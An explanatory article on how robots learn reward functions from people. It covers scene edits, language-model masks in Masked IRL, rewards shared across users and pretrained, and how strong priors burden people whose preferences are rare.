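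Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 31.7 in a separate group who had guided an arm by hand. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Some participants liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

### Changing one thing at a time

A robot can choose two trajectories that differ mainly in one feature. A person can do something similar with the scene edits from Ngui and colleagues, in which only one object moves while the robot repeats the same motion. Their method, FERRET (October 2026), learns from these edits and from ordinary feature traces, in which the person moves the arm. People give both in extended reality with a virtual arm, which can't knock over a real cup.

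The relational model, the most successful one tested, describes each object by its type, its attributes, such as "open" or "fragile", and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left changes its relative position in the same way as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right, so the model can learn the same feature from either kind of trace.

In the test with a laptop beside a cup, where moving the arm could not separate the effects of the two objects, only the relational model learned from scene edits to avoid just the laptop. Two models that learned their own relations between objects penalised too wide an area. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* couldn't link the penalty to the laptop because its inputs contained too little information about the scene.

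The better signal helped only when the designer had chosen suitable inputs. Ordinary users have not tried the method yet, but Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

Scene edits can express some preferences that pushes can't, such as a wish to keep two objects on the table apart. But an edit leaves the robot's motion unchanged, so it can't teach the robot anything about speed or posture. FERRET also learns only the feature, not its weight. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could stop moving the object exactly where the motion becomes acceptable, which might reveal how much the feature counts, but they haven't tested this.

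### Using a language model to narrow the reward

A short instruction can sometimes replace many demonstrations. If the person guides the cup around the laptop and says "Stay away from the laptop", the robot has good reason to discount other explanations of the path. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn such instructions into constraints on the reward.

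The robot represents each moment as 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. A neural network computes the reward from these numbers and the instruction. For each demonstration, the language model GPT-4o produces a *mask*, a list that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the instruction.

The simplest way to use the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a mistake in the mask would remove useful information completely. Hwang and colleagues instead train the network to minimise

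demonstration loss + λ·Σ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The first part measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations. In the second part, the training program adds random noise to one number at a time. If the mask marks number j as irrelevant, mⱼ is 0 and any resulting change in the reward adds a penalty. For example, if the reward changes from 0.7 to 0.3 when only the person's position changes, the penalty is 0.4·λ. If the mask marks that position as relevant, there is no penalty. Because the penalty is finite, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask.

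The researchers simulated 242 preferences, each a combination of liking, disliking or ignoring five features. A network that received the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as their method. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

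The network needs fewer demonstrations for each new preference, but it must first train on others. In the main experiment, it had trained on 40 other preferences with up to ten demonstrations each, so a designer starting from nothing would still need several hundred.

Real instructions are often vaguer, like "Stay away" or "Table". In these cases, the language model GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes clearer instructions. Its proposals included the right one 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how good the masks were.

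| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

If the mask includes an irrelevant number, the robot only saves fewer signals, but if it leaves out a relevant one, the training pushes the robot to ignore something the person cares about. Clarification made this second error slightly more common. The test covered only six preferences with one feature each, and the researchers trained the reward on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so results might be worse in ordinary use.

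In another test, the robot learned from 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real arm. When it then chose trajectories for new preferences, their regret was 44.8% lower with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks.

Even a perfect mask covers only what the person mentions. For "Stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues give an accurate mask that keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and drops everything else, including the hand's orientation. But the person may also want the cup upright and think this too obvious to say. Although every demonstration would show an upright cup, the extra penalty would push the reward towards ignoring tilt.

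### Starting from other people

Many people want similar things from a kitchen robot, so it could start with what other users have already taught. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) splits the reward model into two parts. An encoder, trained on the trajectories of all users together, turns the raw situation into a compact description. The second part turns that description into a reward. One user's labels are too few and too noisy to train a stable reward model on their own, so the method trains a separate version of the second part for each group of similar users.

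The encoder learns without anyone specifying which features to preserve, a difficulty the paper acknowledges. If it drops a detail that matters only to one person, that person's answers can't restore it, because the method freezes the encoder before learning the rewards. Someone whose wishes differ from those of the rest of their group may also get the group's reward instead of their own.

A robot can also begin with a pretrained reward model. Bıyık describes ReWiND, which learns to estimate a task's progress from video. It uses existing image and language networks, videos from other robots and a handful of demonstrations for each of several tasks. For a new task, the robot needs only a description in words and then practises with the estimated progress as its reward. This could greatly reduce the signals needed to teach a robot to deliver coffee. It helps less with learning how much of a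 detour a particular person would accept, since both routes complete the task.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) leaves more room for the individual. It treats an existing reward as a first guess and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction:

R = R_prior + R_correction

The robot can learn the correction quickly if its first guess is nearly right, because the correction is small, but if the guess is badly wrong for this person, the robot first has to use the comparisons to undo it.

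### What an unusual preference costs

The robot uses its prior to fill in what a person did not say, which disadvantages people whom the prior describes badly. Suppose nearly everyone wants coffee kept away from their laptop, but a few people don't mind and would rather have it quickly. The robot expects people to answer in line with their preference 80% of the time, so each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4. The table shows how many consistent answers the robot needs to become at least 95% sure of a person's true preference.

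| Starting probability of the common preference | Answers needed if the person has the common preference | Answers needed if the person has the rare one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 99% | 0 | 6 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

If 99% of people really have the common preference, the prior reduces the average number of answers from 3 to 0.06, although one person in a hundred has to give twice as many as before. If the designer took the 99% figure from a language model or from users in another country, many more people may have to give twice as many. The last row corresponds to a mask that deletes an input.

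Choosing questions by information gain can make this worse. If the robot starts out 50% sure that a person minds coffee near the laptop, asking about it gains 0.28 bits on average. At 99% it gains only 0.012, so a robot that asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.05 bits never asks. A person who doesn't mind then has to correct the robot unprompted, for instance by pushing the arm back onto the straight route. If each push counts for as much as an answer, it takes six pushes before the robot is 95% sure that they don't mind.
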